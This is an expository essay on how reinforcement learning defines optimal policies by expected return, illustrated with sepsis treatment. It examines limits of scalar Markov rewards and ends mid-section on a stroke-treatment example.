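# Maximising expected future reward as the standard of optimal decisions in reinforcement learning, and its limits in medicine

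## The optimal policy: states, actions, rewards and expected return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A decision maker acts, the situation changes (partly because of the action), and the decision maker receives a number called the reward, then acts again. Researchers judge a rule for making these decisions, called a policy, by how much total future reward it collects on average, usually with later rewards counting for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy does better by this standard. The standard came from engineering and management problems, where the reward was often money or time. Researchers have since applied it to medicine, where it is much less clear what the reward should be, and where a reader can easily mistake "optimal" for a recommendation.

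Much of the medical work concerns sepsis, a life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to an infection. Blood pressure often falls in intensive care patients with sepsis. Clinicians respond with intravenous fluids, which fill the circulation, and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too much of either is harmful, and doctors differ a good deal over the amounts, which is partly why researchers hope to learn a better rule from data. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) point to this variation in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, which uses sepsis as its running example.

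A team treating one such patient might reconsider the fluids and vasopressors every four hours. Each decision affects the patient's condition at the next review. Fluid given at noon may raise the blood pressure by four o'clock, but it may also leave the lungs less able to cope with more. Gottesman and colleagues contrast such decisions with one-off prediction, a more common use of AI. They say the long-run effect of a treatment decision is harder to estimate because the decision changes both the patient's later health and the later treatment options.

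### The Markov decision process

The standard mathematical form for such a problem is the Markov decision process. This account follows *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, but uses the sepsis patient as the example instead of robots and board games.

The *state* $s$ is the information about the patient used to make the decision, such as blood pressure, heart rate, laboratory results and age at the review. The *action* $a$ is what the team does for the next four hours. Sepsis studies commonly divide the doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gives 25 possible actions. The *transition probability* $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that a patient in state $s$ who receives action $a$ will be in state $s'$ at the next review. For any state and action, these probabilities add up to 1 over all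 possible next states.

A *reward*, always a single number, follows each action. In the simplest scheme, the reward is zero until the end of the patient's stay, then +1 if the patient survives and −1 if the patient dies. *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) uses this terminal reward, though other studies add intermediate rewards. An *episode* is one run of the process, here one patient's stay. It ends when the patient reaches a terminal state, such as recovery or death, after which there are no further rewards.

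The Markov assumption is that, given the present state and action, earlier history makes no further difference to what happens next. The textbook treats this as a requirement on the state, which must include whatever in the past matters for the future. As a claim about patients, the assumption would be plainly false, since bodies carry the effects of what happened yesterday. If four litres of fluid on Monday change how the lungs will cope on Tuesday, the state must include the running total of fluid.

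It is doubtful whether any list of measured features achieves this for a septic patient, so many authors prefer to start from a *partially observable* Markov decision process, in which the patient's true condition is hidden and the decision maker sees only readings that depend on it. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2025) describes the exact solution, which replaces the state with a belief, a probability distribution over the hidden conditions given everything seen so far, but he calls the resulting computation "wildly intractable". In practice, researchers compress the readings into a manageable list of numbers and treat that list as the state. The graph-based study just mentioned does this with a learned encoding of each patient's data, aggregated over four hours.

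By convention, the reward is part of the environment, like the patient's physiology, and is outside the decision maker's control. The textbook's reason is that the reward defines the task. In a hospital, somebody therefore has to write the reward down before any learning begins, and it stays fixed in every later step of the mathematics.

### Policies, returns and values

A *policy*, written $\pi$, is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each action. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, such as fluid level 3 and vasopressor level 2 for a particular combination of blood pressure and laboratory results. A stationary policy applies the same rule at every review, however long the patient has been on the ward. The habits of a group of clinicians are also a policy, usually a random one, since two doctors may treat the same patient differently.

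The *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment to the end of the episode, discounted if a discount factor is in use:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and multiplies a reward's weight once for each time step of delay. Rewards are not discounted when $\gamma = 1$, which is fine as long as every episode is sure to end.

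Two patients in the same state, under the same policy, can have very different returns, because one recovers and the other does not. To compare policies one needs a single figure, and the standard figure is the average. The *state value* is the expected return from a state under a given policy, and the *action value* is the expected return when the team first takes action $a$ and follows the policy afterwards:

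$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s], \qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[G_t \mid s, a].$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy $\pi$ from then on. If it is larger than $V^{\pi}(s)$ for some action $a$, the policy can be improved in state $s$.

With a terminal reward of +1 for survival or −1 for death and no discounting, the value equals the chance of survival minus the chance of death, or $2p - 1$ where $p$ is the chance of survival. A value of 0.5 means a 75% chance of survival, and 0 means a 50% chance.

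An *optimal policy* has a value at least as high as every other policy's in every state, for the stated reward and discount. Murphy notes that choosing such a policy is a case of the maximum expected utility principle of decision theory, under which one should pick the option whose outcomes have the highest average worth. Here, reward takes the place of utility.

### The Bellman optimality equation

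Finding an optimal policy by trying out plans is infeasible even in small problems. Reviewing a patient's treatment every four hours for three days involves 18 decisions. With 25 possible actions at each decision, there are more than $10^{25}$ possible treatment sequences. Even this count includes only fixed schedules, which do not adapt to the patient's response.

The way round this is an equation that the optimal values must satisfy, named after the American mathematician Richard Bellman:

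$$V^*(s) = \max_{a} \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \Big].$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the highest value that any policy achieves from state $s$, and $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward of the current step. The equation is easiest to read from the right. $V^*(s')$ is the value of finding the patient in state $s'$ four hours from now if every later decision is optimal. The sum averages this value over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities under action $a$, and the factor $\gamma$ discounts the average for one step of delay. Adding $r(s,a)$ gives the expected return of taking action $a$ now and acting optimally afterwards, so the bracket is the optimal action value $Q^*(s,a)$. The maximum then selects the best action.

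The equation summarises all the later decisions in one number, $V^*(s')$. This is valid partly because the return is a sum. It splits into the next reward and the discounted return from the next step onwards, $G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma G_{t+1}$, and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. The equation also requires the Markov property. If the best way to treat a patient in state $s'$ depended on how the patient had got there, one number per state could not summarise the future, and the equation would fail. Given the property, the best continuation from $s'$ is the same whatever came before, so one can settle the later decisions without knowing the earlier ones. Bellman called this the principle of optimality.

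$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, which is a system with one equation and one unknown value for each state. When the transition probabilities are known, the standard way to solve it is *value iteration*. One starts with any guess at the values, uses the right-hand side to compute new ones, and repeats. Murphy explains that this works when $\gamma$ is below 1 because each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so the errors shrink towards zero whatever the starting guess.

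Once the optimal values are known, choosing a treatment requires looking only one step ahead. In each state, one computes the bracketed expression for each of the 25 actions and chooses the action with the largest value. Computer scientists call this a greedy choice, usually as a criticism of looking only at the next step, but here one step is enough because $V^*$ already accounts for everything that comes after. With a table of $Q^*$, one only has to look up the patient's state and choose the action with the largest entry. This lookup requires no transition probabilities, which is an important advantage in medicine, where nobody knows them.

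### What the theory guarantees

For a problem with finitely many states and actions and a discount factor below 1, the optimal value function is the only solution of the Bellman optimality equation, and any policy that is greedy with respect to that function is optimal. There is also always a deterministic, stationary policy that is optimal from every starting state. The lecture notes *MDP Basics* present these results as the fundamental theorem of the subject.

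Some policy is at least as good as every other in every state because the action a policy prescribes in one state does not restrict what it may prescribe in another. The same policy can therefore include the best action for a patient in shock and the best action for a stable patient. Comparing policies state by state would not guarantee this on its own, because it gives only a partial ordering, which need not have a greatest element. For example, one policy might do better than another for patients who arrive in shock and worse for patients who arrive fairly stable, so neither is at least as good as the other in every state.

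Similar reasoning shows that more complicated policies do no better. Choosing randomly between two treatments gives an average of their action values, which cannot exceed the larger one. Using the patient's full history does not help either, because under the Markov property the current state already contains all the relevant information. Several policies may be optimal if actions tie, but they all have the same values. These conclusions also hold without discounting if every policy is certain to end the episode.

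Showing that an optimal policy exists in a known model does not provide one for a hospital ward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* lists three conditions for solving the equation directly, which it describes as "rarely true in practice": the transition probabilities are accurately known, there is enough computing power to finish the calculation, and the states have the Markov property. Its example is backgammon, where the rules give the probabilities exactly but the game's roughly $10^{20}$ states require too much computation. In sepsis, the difficulty is mainly that the probabilities are unknown and the Markov property is at best approximate.

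### Two treatments for an unstable patient

A very small example shows the whole machinery at work. The numbers are invented, and come from no study.

At each review of an unstable patient, the team can choose aggressive or cautious care. Within the next step the patient recovers, dies or stays unstable, with the probabilities below. The reward is +1 for recovery, −1 for death and 0 for staying unstable, with no discounting.

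| Care | Recover | Die | Stay unstable | Value if always used | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Cautious | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.714 | 85.7% |

There is only one state in which a decision arises, so there are only two deterministic stationary policies: always aggressive and always cautious. Let $V_A$ be the value of the unstable state under the aggressive policy. With probability 0.6 the return is +1, with probability 0.2 it is −1, and with probability 0.2 the patient is back where they started, facing the value $V_A$ again:

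$$V_A = 0.6 \times 1 + 0.2 \times (-1) + 0.2\, V_A, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.8\, V_A = 0.4 \quad\text{and}\quad V_A = 0.50.$$

The cautious policy gives

$$V_C = 0.3 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-1) + 0.65\, V_C, \quad\text{so}\quad 0.35\, V_C = 0.25 \quad\text{and}\quad V_C \approx 0.714.$$

Since every patient eventually recovers or dies, the chance of survival depends only on the ratio of the recovery chance to the death chance. Aggressive care produces three recoveries for each death (0.6 against 0.2), so 75% of patients survive. Cautious care produces six (0.3 against 0.05), so 6/7, or 85.7%, survive. Doubling these survival chances and subtracting 1 gives the values 0.50 and 0.714 again.

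We can confirm that cautious care is optimal by checking that its value, 0.714, satisfies the Bellman equation. Aggressive care for one step, followed by cautious care, gives $0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.714 = 0.543$. Cautious care throughout gives $0.25 + 0.65 \times 0.714 = 0.714$. The larger of these is 0.714, so the equation holds. It does not hold for the aggressive policy, which has a value of 0.50. One step of cautious care followed by a return to aggressive care gives $0.25 + 0.65 \times 0.50 = 0.575$, and this single change is enough to show that the policy can be improved. Choosing by a fair coin toss at each review gives about 0.565, which is between the values of the two policies.

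Over the next four hours alone, aggressive care looks better, with an expected immediate reward of 0.4 against 0.25 for cautious care, because it resolves far more cases at once. But cautious care also gives a 65% chance, which aggressive care lacks, of still having a patient to treat at the next review, with good prospects. Comparing immediate rewards leaves out the value of that chance. The Bellman equation includes it, with a value of 0.714 for each patient still being treated at that review.

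Value iteration shows this happening pass by pass. From a starting guess of zero, the first pass gives a value of 0.40 and favours aggressive care. The second gives 0.51 and favours cautious care. Later passes also favour cautious care, and their values rise through 0.58, 0.63 and 0.66 towards 0.714. The error shrinks even without a discount because the chance that the episode continues is never more than 0.65. The value after n passes is also the best obtainable with n decisions left, if a patient who is still unstable at the cut-off counts for zero. With such a deadline, the best rule is to give cautious care until the final review and then switch to aggressive care, so the same patient in the same condition would get different treatment depending on how many reviews were left. The example has a stationary optimal policy because it has no deadline, which makes the decision problem the same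 at every review.

### From known probabilities to hospital records

The example gave the transition probabilities in a table, and the early theory also assumed they were known. Bellman developed the method of working with value functions in the 1950s, naming it dynamic programming, and published the Markov decision process in 1957. Researchers applied the idea in operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like warehouses and queues. Ronald Howard's method of policy iteration came from the problem of deciding where to mail Sears catalogues. It evaluates a policy, improves it by looking one step ahead, and repeats. The check on the aggressive policy above was one round of this method.

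Reinforcement learning took over the equation and dropped the table. It joined Bellman's line of work to a separate tradition of research on trial-and-error learning, with roots in animal psychology, and the two came fully together only in the late 1980s, notably in the work of Chris Watkins. His method, Q-learning, keeps a running estimate of every action value. Each time that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to reward $r$ and a new state $s'$, the estimate moves a little:

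$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta \Big[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a) \Big],$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the correction. This is the Bellman equation with one observed outcome in place of the sum over possible outcomes. Over many repetitions the outcomes turn up in proportion to their probabilities, so nobody needs to know the probabilities in advance.

Ordinarily the learning program gathers these observations itself, and it must sometimes try actions that look bad to find out whether they are. A bad action might lose a game of backgammon, but in intensive care it could kill a patient, so no hospital would let a program vary the vasopressor dose to see what happens. Medical work therefore almost always uses *offline reinforcement learning*, which learns a policy from recorded decisions without trying new actions on patients. *Stable CDE Autoencoders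 with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses typical data. They come from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records, and are processed as in a widely followed 2018 sepsis study by Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues. They cover 19,418 adults with sepsis, each described by 33 features, with the usual 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors as actions. The evidence is retrospective, because clinicians chose every treatment in the data before the learning began.

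The *behaviour policy* is the policy that produced the recorded data, here the clinicians' past practice. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of a new policy from data recorded under the behaviour policy. Gottesman and colleagues explain that most methods weight each patient's history according to whether the clinicians' decisions match those the new policy would have made. How far the resulting estimate can be trusted is a large and separate question.

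In the two-treatment example, suppose that the clinicians had given aggressive care to every unstable patient. With enough records, we could accurately estimate the 75% survival rate, but the records would contain no data on cautious care, so no algorithm could recover the figure of 85.7% from them. A learning method still needs a value for the untried action, because the update rule above takes a maximum over all actions, including ones that no clinician chose in that state. An arbitrary overestimate of that value can make the policy choose the untried action. Some offline methods address this by keeping the learned policy close to actions that occur in the records. *medR* (2026), a study of reward design on a newer edition of the same database, uses a method of this type for its sepsis task.

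Records can also mislead about treatments that do appear in them. Gottesman and colleagues give the example of severely ill patients who receive fluids earlier than healthier patients but still do worse. If the state leaves out how ill the patients were, early fluids will look harmful.

### Optimal relative to what

In the example, cautious care is optimal given the table, the rewards of +1 and −1, the absence of discounting and the choice between two treatments. Changing any one of these can change the answer, even when the mathematics is correct. The result is not a medical endorsement of cautious care, and would not be one even if the probabilities came from a real hospital.

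The reward is the easiest to vary. Suppose the hospital also subtracts a small penalty $c$ for each step spent in intensive care. An episode lasts 1.25 steps on average under aggressive care and about 2.86 steps under cautious care, so the values become $0.5 - 1.25c$ and $0.714 - 2.86c$. Aggressive care is optimal once $c$ exceeds about 0.133, although it still saves only 75% of patients, against 85.7% under cautious care. Subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the ranking of policies in a discounted process that never ends, but it can when one policy finishes sooner than another. A strong enough discount also reverses the ranking, even with the original reward.

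The set of allowed actions also matters. If we add a third treatment with chances of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.45, survival under it is 0.5/0.55, or 90.9%. Cautious care is then no longer optimal, although survival under it has not changed. The usual grid of 25 actions in sepsis research covers only fluids and vasopressors. Gottesman and colleagues list antibiotics and mechanical ventilation among the other decisions intensive-care doctors have to make. If the action set leaves these out, an optimal policy is at most the best rule for fluids and vasopressors, given whatever the clinicians did about the rest. It also specifies only dose ranges, because each of the 25 actions groups many different doses.

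The influence of the state description is the least visible and perhaps the most important. Suppose that "unstable" in the example covers two kinds of patient in equal numbers. Aggressive care works well for the first kind, with chances of 0.8, 0.05 and 0.15, and badly for the second, with chances of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Cautious care works equally well for both. The averages for aggressive care are the 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 of the original table, so anyone who records only "unstable" will get the same table and again find cautious care optimal, with 85.7% survival. But under aggressive care, 94.1% of the first kind survive and only 53.3% of the second. If the state description distinguished the two kinds, aggressive care would be optimal for the first and cautious care for the second, and overall survival would rise to 89.9%.

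The coarse description also breaks the Markov property. A patient who is still unstable after a step of aggressive care has a 62.5% chance of being of the second kind, so the next step will go worse than the table predicts. Always giving aggressive care would save 73.7% of patients, not 75%. The error is small here, but solving the Bellman equation does not reveal it.

Published sepsis models differ on these points. The study of 19,418 patients reduced 48 extracted variables to 33 features. *medR* uses 7,501 patients and 46 features, and updates the patient description every hour. The populations for which a policy might be optimal also differ, because *medR* excludes, among others, patients with hospital stays under 24 hours, while the larger study excludes admissions in which treatment was withdrawn.

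The four-hour interval is also a modelling choice. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025) compares the results of running the same learning procedure on recorded sepsis cases with steps of one, two, four and eight hours. The step length determines both how often the policy selects an action and what that action represents, since an action consists of the total volume of fluid and the maximum dose of vasopressor within the step. With eight-hour steps, a patient who needed a high vasopressor dose for twenty minutes and one who needed it for the full eight hours can count as having received the same vasopressor treatment, whereas one-hour steps would distinguish them. Two groups that choose different step lengths can therefore start from the same hospital database, solve their models exactly, and still arrive at different optimal treatments for the same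 patient.

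## Reward as a single number: what the criterion assumes about goals

The Bellman equation needs a reward at every step, and each reward has to be a single number. In 2004 Richard Sutton, co-author of the textbook used above, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. If he is right, the only difficulty is finding a reward function that expresses what clinicians want from treatment, but if he is wrong, some reasonable aims of treatment cannot be expressed by any reward function.

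In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton made a claim much larger than the reward hypothesis. They argued that "reward is enough", meaning that we can understand intelligence and its associated abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles might have to learn navigation, tool use and persuasion to collect more of them. Their claim is about the abilities that would emerge from pursuing a reward in a rich enough environment, whereas the reward hypothesis is about the goals that a reward can express. Only the reward hypothesis matters for medicine, and someone can believe that a reward can express the aims of sepsis treatment while doubting that the pebble collector would ever become intelligent.

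### From preferences to a reward

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They define a goal by preferences instead of numbers, as a ranking of histories. A *history* is the record of everything observed and done, such as one patient's whole stay. Because treatment is uncertain, the goal also ranks probability distributions over histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some point in time onwards, its distribution of histories always ranks at least as high. The hypothesis holds when this ranking of policies agrees with the ranking by expected total reward.

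Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory. Here $A \succsim B$ means "A is at least as good as B" and $A \sim B$ means "A and B are equally good", where A, B and C may be uncertain prospects.

- *Completeness*: for any A and B, either $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$.
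- *Independence*: $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any C and any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Mixing both options with the same third prospect leaves their order alone.
- *Continuity*: if $A \succsim B \succsim C$, there is a probability $p$ at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.

When all four conditions hold, each history has a *utility* $u$, and one prospect is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The preferences determine $u$ except for its zero and unit, which can be chosen freely, as with a temperature scale.

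This already provides a reward of a sort. The reward for a step can be the change in utility that the step brings about, $u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h$ is the history so far and $h \cdot t$ is the same history with step $t$ added. The changes add up to the utility of the whole stay (if the empty history counts as zero). But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened since admission, whereas a Markov decision process needs one that depends only on the present step. Bowling and colleagues therefore add a fifth condition, *temporal γ-indifference*. Let A and B be two ways the stay might continue, and let $t$ be a step that comes before either of them. In terms of utility, the condition is

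$$u(t \cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(A) - u(B)\,], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

So the earlier step may shrink the difference between the two continuations, or remove it altogether, but it may never reverse their order.

Their main theorem is that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there are a reward $r(t)$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ for which

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

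This has the same form as the return, except that the discount may vary from step to step. The preferences determine the rewards only up to a positive multiple, so doubling every reward leaves the preferences unchanged, and the size of a reward means nothing by itself. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the words of a language and takes their meaning to be the ranking of policies they produce.

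The theorem turns a vague dispute about numbers into five definite questions about what people want, but it neither confirms nor refutes Sutton's hypothesis. Bowling and colleagues also set aside the common objection that people often choose inconsistently. Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that they do, and doctors are probably no exception. But inconsistent choices are evidence about how people pursue their goals, and a goal may be consistent even when people pursue it badly. A serious counterexample to the hypothesis has to be an aim that clinicians or patients would still endorse after thinking it over.

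### Testing the conditions on patients

The cases that follow are invented illustrations and report no study of what patients or doctors prefer.

Completeness requires a family weighing survival with severe brain damage against death within the week to prefer one or judge the two equally good. They may be unable to do either. To tell whether they are indifferent or have no view, we can improve one option slightly, for example by sparing the surviving patient one painful procedure. A family that had judged the options equally good would now prefer survival, so one that still cannot choose was not indifferent.

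Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) take this problem seriously in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang on values that may have no common measure, and the economist Robert Aumann, who criticised the axiom in 1962 for demanding too much of the person who holds the preferences. Even a simple reward involves the comparison. A terminal reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death gives life with severe brain damage the same value as full recovery. A research team that chooses this reward has given a definite answer to the family's question, quite possibly without noticing.

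Transitivity is harder to reject, though a sensible-looking rule can violate it by accident. Suppose a clinician picks the treatment with the higher survival rate, unless the rates are within three percentage points of each other, when she picks the gentler one. Treatment X has 80% survival, Y has 78% and is gentler, and Z has 76% and is the gentlest. She prefers Y to X and Z to Y, but X to Z, because their survival rates differ by four points. No reward can reproduce these preferences, because Y would need a higher number than X, Z a higher number than Y, and X a higher number than Z. Most people would reject the clinician's rule rather than the axiom.

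Independence looks equally innocent at first. If one drug is better than another for a patient, it should remain better when there is a 30% chance that tomorrow's blood test will rule out both. But consider two patients who need the same liver, are equally ill and would benefit equally. Let A be the outcome in which the first patient receives it and B the outcome in which the second does. The hospital has no reason to favour either, so $A \sim B$. Someone who thinks it fairer to draw lots than simply to hand the liver to one of them ranks the lottery above both A and B. Independence forbids this. Since $A \sim B$, mixing each of them half and half with B must give equally good prospects, and so

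$$\tfrac12 A + \tfrac12 B \;\sim\; \tfrac12 B + \tfrac12 B = B.$$

The lottery's expected utility is the average of two equal utilities, so it cannot be higher than either of them.

A defender of the axiom can reply that the outcomes are described incompletely, because the second patient receiving the liver after a fair draw is a different history from the same patient receiving it because the doctor picked him. If an outcome is worth 1.1 after a fair draw and 1 without one, the lottery is worth 1.1 and preferring it violates no axiom. The state must then record whether a draw has taken place. Otherwise, a hospital that prefers the lottery to either fixed choice would face the same two options after drawing the second patient's name, and would want to draw again.

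This reply works, but it comes at a price. If one may redescribe the outcomes whenever a preference breaks independence, the axiom no longer excludes anything. The sensible limit is to redescribe only when the new description names something people care about, and fairness surely qualifies. But then the reward has to depend on how the decision came about as well as on who lived, and a reward for survival alone does not. (Some attitudes to risk also conflict with independence, a separate difficulty that concerns the use of the expectation.)

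Continuity fails for a person who would gladly have an operation for chronic knee pain at zero risk of death but would refuse it at any risk, even one in a billion. She has no break-even probability. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, call this pattern "Safety First", in which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it outweighs everything else. They build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner, who dropped continuity and kept the other three axioms. Under his theorem a person still maximises expected utility, but each utility is an ordered list of numbers. Options are ranked by the first number, and by the second only if the first numbers are exactly equal. Safety First cannot be represented by a single number and needs a list of two, in effect the probability of avoiding the terrible outcome and then the ordinary reward.

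Probably few people rank survival strictly above relief from suffering. Patients accept the small risks of a general anaesthetic for operations that will relieve pain without lengthening their lives. Under a strict ranking, a treatment with a survival rate 0.0001 percentage points higher would be preferred however much suffering it caused. Since two estimated survival rates almost never tie exactly, suffering would almost never affect the choice. Of the four classical conditions, continuity is probably the easiest to accept in medicine.

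### A fluid limit and the Markov condition

The fifth condition fails in an ordinary case. Suppose a ward wants to limit the total fluid a patient receives over 24 hours, and the state contains only the patient's present blood pressure, heart rate and laboratory results. Giving another litre is better than giving none after a day without fluid, but worse after four litres. The earlier doses reverse which continuation is better, and no $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 can do that.

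We can see the impossibility directly by cutting the problem down to two reviews. At each one, the team gives a litre or does not. The patient looks the same both times, so the state records only which review it is. One litre in total is right, none is too little and two are too much. Let $g_1$ and $n_1$ be the rewards for giving and not giving fluid at the first review, and $g_2$ and $n_2$ those at the second. Then

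$$(g_1 + n_2) + (n_1 + g_2) = (g_1 + g_2) + (n_1 + n_2).$$

The left side contains the returns of the two correct plans, and the right side contains those of the two wrong ones. If both correct plans scored higher than both wrong plans, the left side would be larger, but the two sides are equal whatever numbers we choose. Discounting does not change this, because it multiplies $g_2$ and $n_2$ by the same factor.

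The example has the same structure as one in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies use each action in exactly one state. A *Markov reward* depends only on the present step. In another of their examples, a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Abel, Dabney and colleagues consider three ways of specifying a task: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each, they prove that no Markov reward can express some tasks in some environments. Bowling and colleagues later traced the two-state example to a breach of the fifth condition.

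If the ward wants only an upper limit, so that no fluid and one litre are both acceptable, whether a reward can express the task depends on how the permitted plans must rank. If they need only rank above the two-litre plan, a small penalty for every litre is enough, though it also makes giving no fluid the optimal policy, which the ward never asked for. If the three permitted plans must be equally good, the reward for giving a litre has to equal the reward for withholding it at each review, and then two litres score as well as one. Abel and colleagues distinguish these two standards and find that many tasks can be expressed under the looser one but not the stricter one.

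They also checked how often the problem arises in small artificial environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each setting they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and used linear programming to test whether a Markov reward could express each one. In nearly every setting some sets were inexpressible, and the expressible share fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They warn that these trends may be peculiar to the environments they used, and randomly drawn tasks are a poor guide to how often a reward would fail to express a clinical aim. They proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both. This result is more directly relevant to medicine, because two hospitals whose patients respond differently to treatment could share an aim and still need different rewards.

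However, some Markov reward can always make a given deterministic, stationary policy optimal, as Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The limits appear when the reward must also rank the other policies correctly. Skalse and Abate think this ranking matters because nobody finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that learning methods produce. The reward has to do the same in sepsis research.

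The solution is to include in the state whatever the goal refers to. In the two-review problem, this means splitting the second state according to whether the patient has already had a litre. A reward of −1 for giving a second litre, −1 for finishing with none, and 0 otherwise then gives both correct plans a return of 0 and both wrong plans a return of −1. The state would have to record earlier fluid here even if that fluid had no physiological effect.

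On a real ward, the repair requires more states. For a limit that applies from midnight to midnight, the state needs the running total and the time of day. A limit over any 24 hours needs the individual doses, because the oldest one drops out of the window at every review. With reviews every four hours and five fluid levels, the previous five doses can form $5^5 = 3{,}125$ combinations, and in principle each description of the patient splits into that many states. Few hospital databases have enough patients to cover them all. Grouping the total into a few bands might work well enough, but the reward would then express the limit only approximately.

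### The case against merging several aims

Treatment usually has several aims at once, such as keeping the patient alive, preventing disability and avoiding weeks on a ventilator. Silver and his co-authors held that a single reward can cover these aims as a weighted combination. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that weighting restricts which policies can be reached, and that people may want some of the policies it excludes. They also raised the practical objection that a system that has received only the total cannot adjust when priorities change, because it never learned what each aim contributed. Nor can it explain a bad decision by showing which aim it sacrificed for which. They favoured *multi-objective reinforcement learning*, in which the system learns a separate value for each aim.

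Vamplew and colleagues argue partly from biology. They doubt that one signal could combine an animal's many drives, such as pain, which calls for an immediate response, and hunger, which can wait. This argument is weaker than their others. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a fixed formula can turn several drives into one number, and that if their weights change with circumstances, the state can include those circumstances. The difficulty therefore lies in how a person wants to combine their aims, not in having many of them.

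Skalse and Abate give an exact answer for goals that depend on the expected return of each objective. Suppose there are $k$ separate rewards with expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ under a policy, and some rule that ranks policies by these returns. A single Markov reward, in the same environment with the same states, can reproduce the ranking only if the rule is equivalent to a fixed weighted sum,

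$$w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2 + \cdots + w_k J_k.$$

Except in degenerate cases, a single reward cannot express strict priority for one objective, a count of how many targets a policy meets, or a preference for the policy whose worst objective is least bad. A stroke unit might want the last of these if it wants neither survival nor independence to fall too far behind. Skalse and Abate compare this result to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which states that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility must be a weighted sum of its members' utilities.

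A single reward can still be useful. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* accepts reward where the five conditions fit, but recommends that researchers know which goals those conditions exclude and consider other ways of stating goals. Convenience is a weaker argument for the single number than it may seem. Abel and Ho list several alternatives, including average reward and constrained objectives, that express more than a Markov reward does and still allow the kind of step-by-step calculation that the Bellman equation makes possible.

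A stronger defence of the single number is that choosing a treatment always involves a trade-off, whether or not anybody writes it down, because the patient will receive only one and whoever chooses it must have put it above the others. Researchers who favour multi-objective methods largely accept this. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) assume that selecting a policy always collapses its several values into one, even if only in the user's mind. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) likewise has the system aim to maximise the user's utility in every case, even when nobody ever states what that utility is. The two camps therefore disagree mainly about who should make the trade-off, and when.

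Even so, the reply is not enough to defend scalar reward. When a doctor chooses one policy from three, we learn only that she put it at least level with the other two on that occasion. Her choice doesn't reveal any weights, and the rule behind it may not be a weighted sum, which is the only kind a Markov reward can reproduce. The family in the brain damage case is the clearest example. They will have to decide by the end of the week, and their decision will look like a preference to anyone who reads the records afterwards, even if they had none.

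Roijers and colleagues describe three situations in which it makes sense to keep the objectives separate. In the first, the weights become known only after planning, as when patients differ in how they regard disability and the team meets each patient later. In the second, the weights never become known, because the people involved cannot state them or, in a committee, do not agree on them. In the third, the weights are known but the rule for combining the objectives is not a weighted sum, which can make the single-objective version of the problem very hard to solve. The second situation is the usual one in medicine. The survey notes that people find it much harder to weigh hypothetical trade-offs than to choose between actual alternatives, so it is better to show them the alternatives first.

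### What the weights hide

Suppose a team has four policies for treating severe stroke, with the following invented results per 100 patients. The score counts a death as 0, survival with severe disability as $w$, and survival without it as 1.

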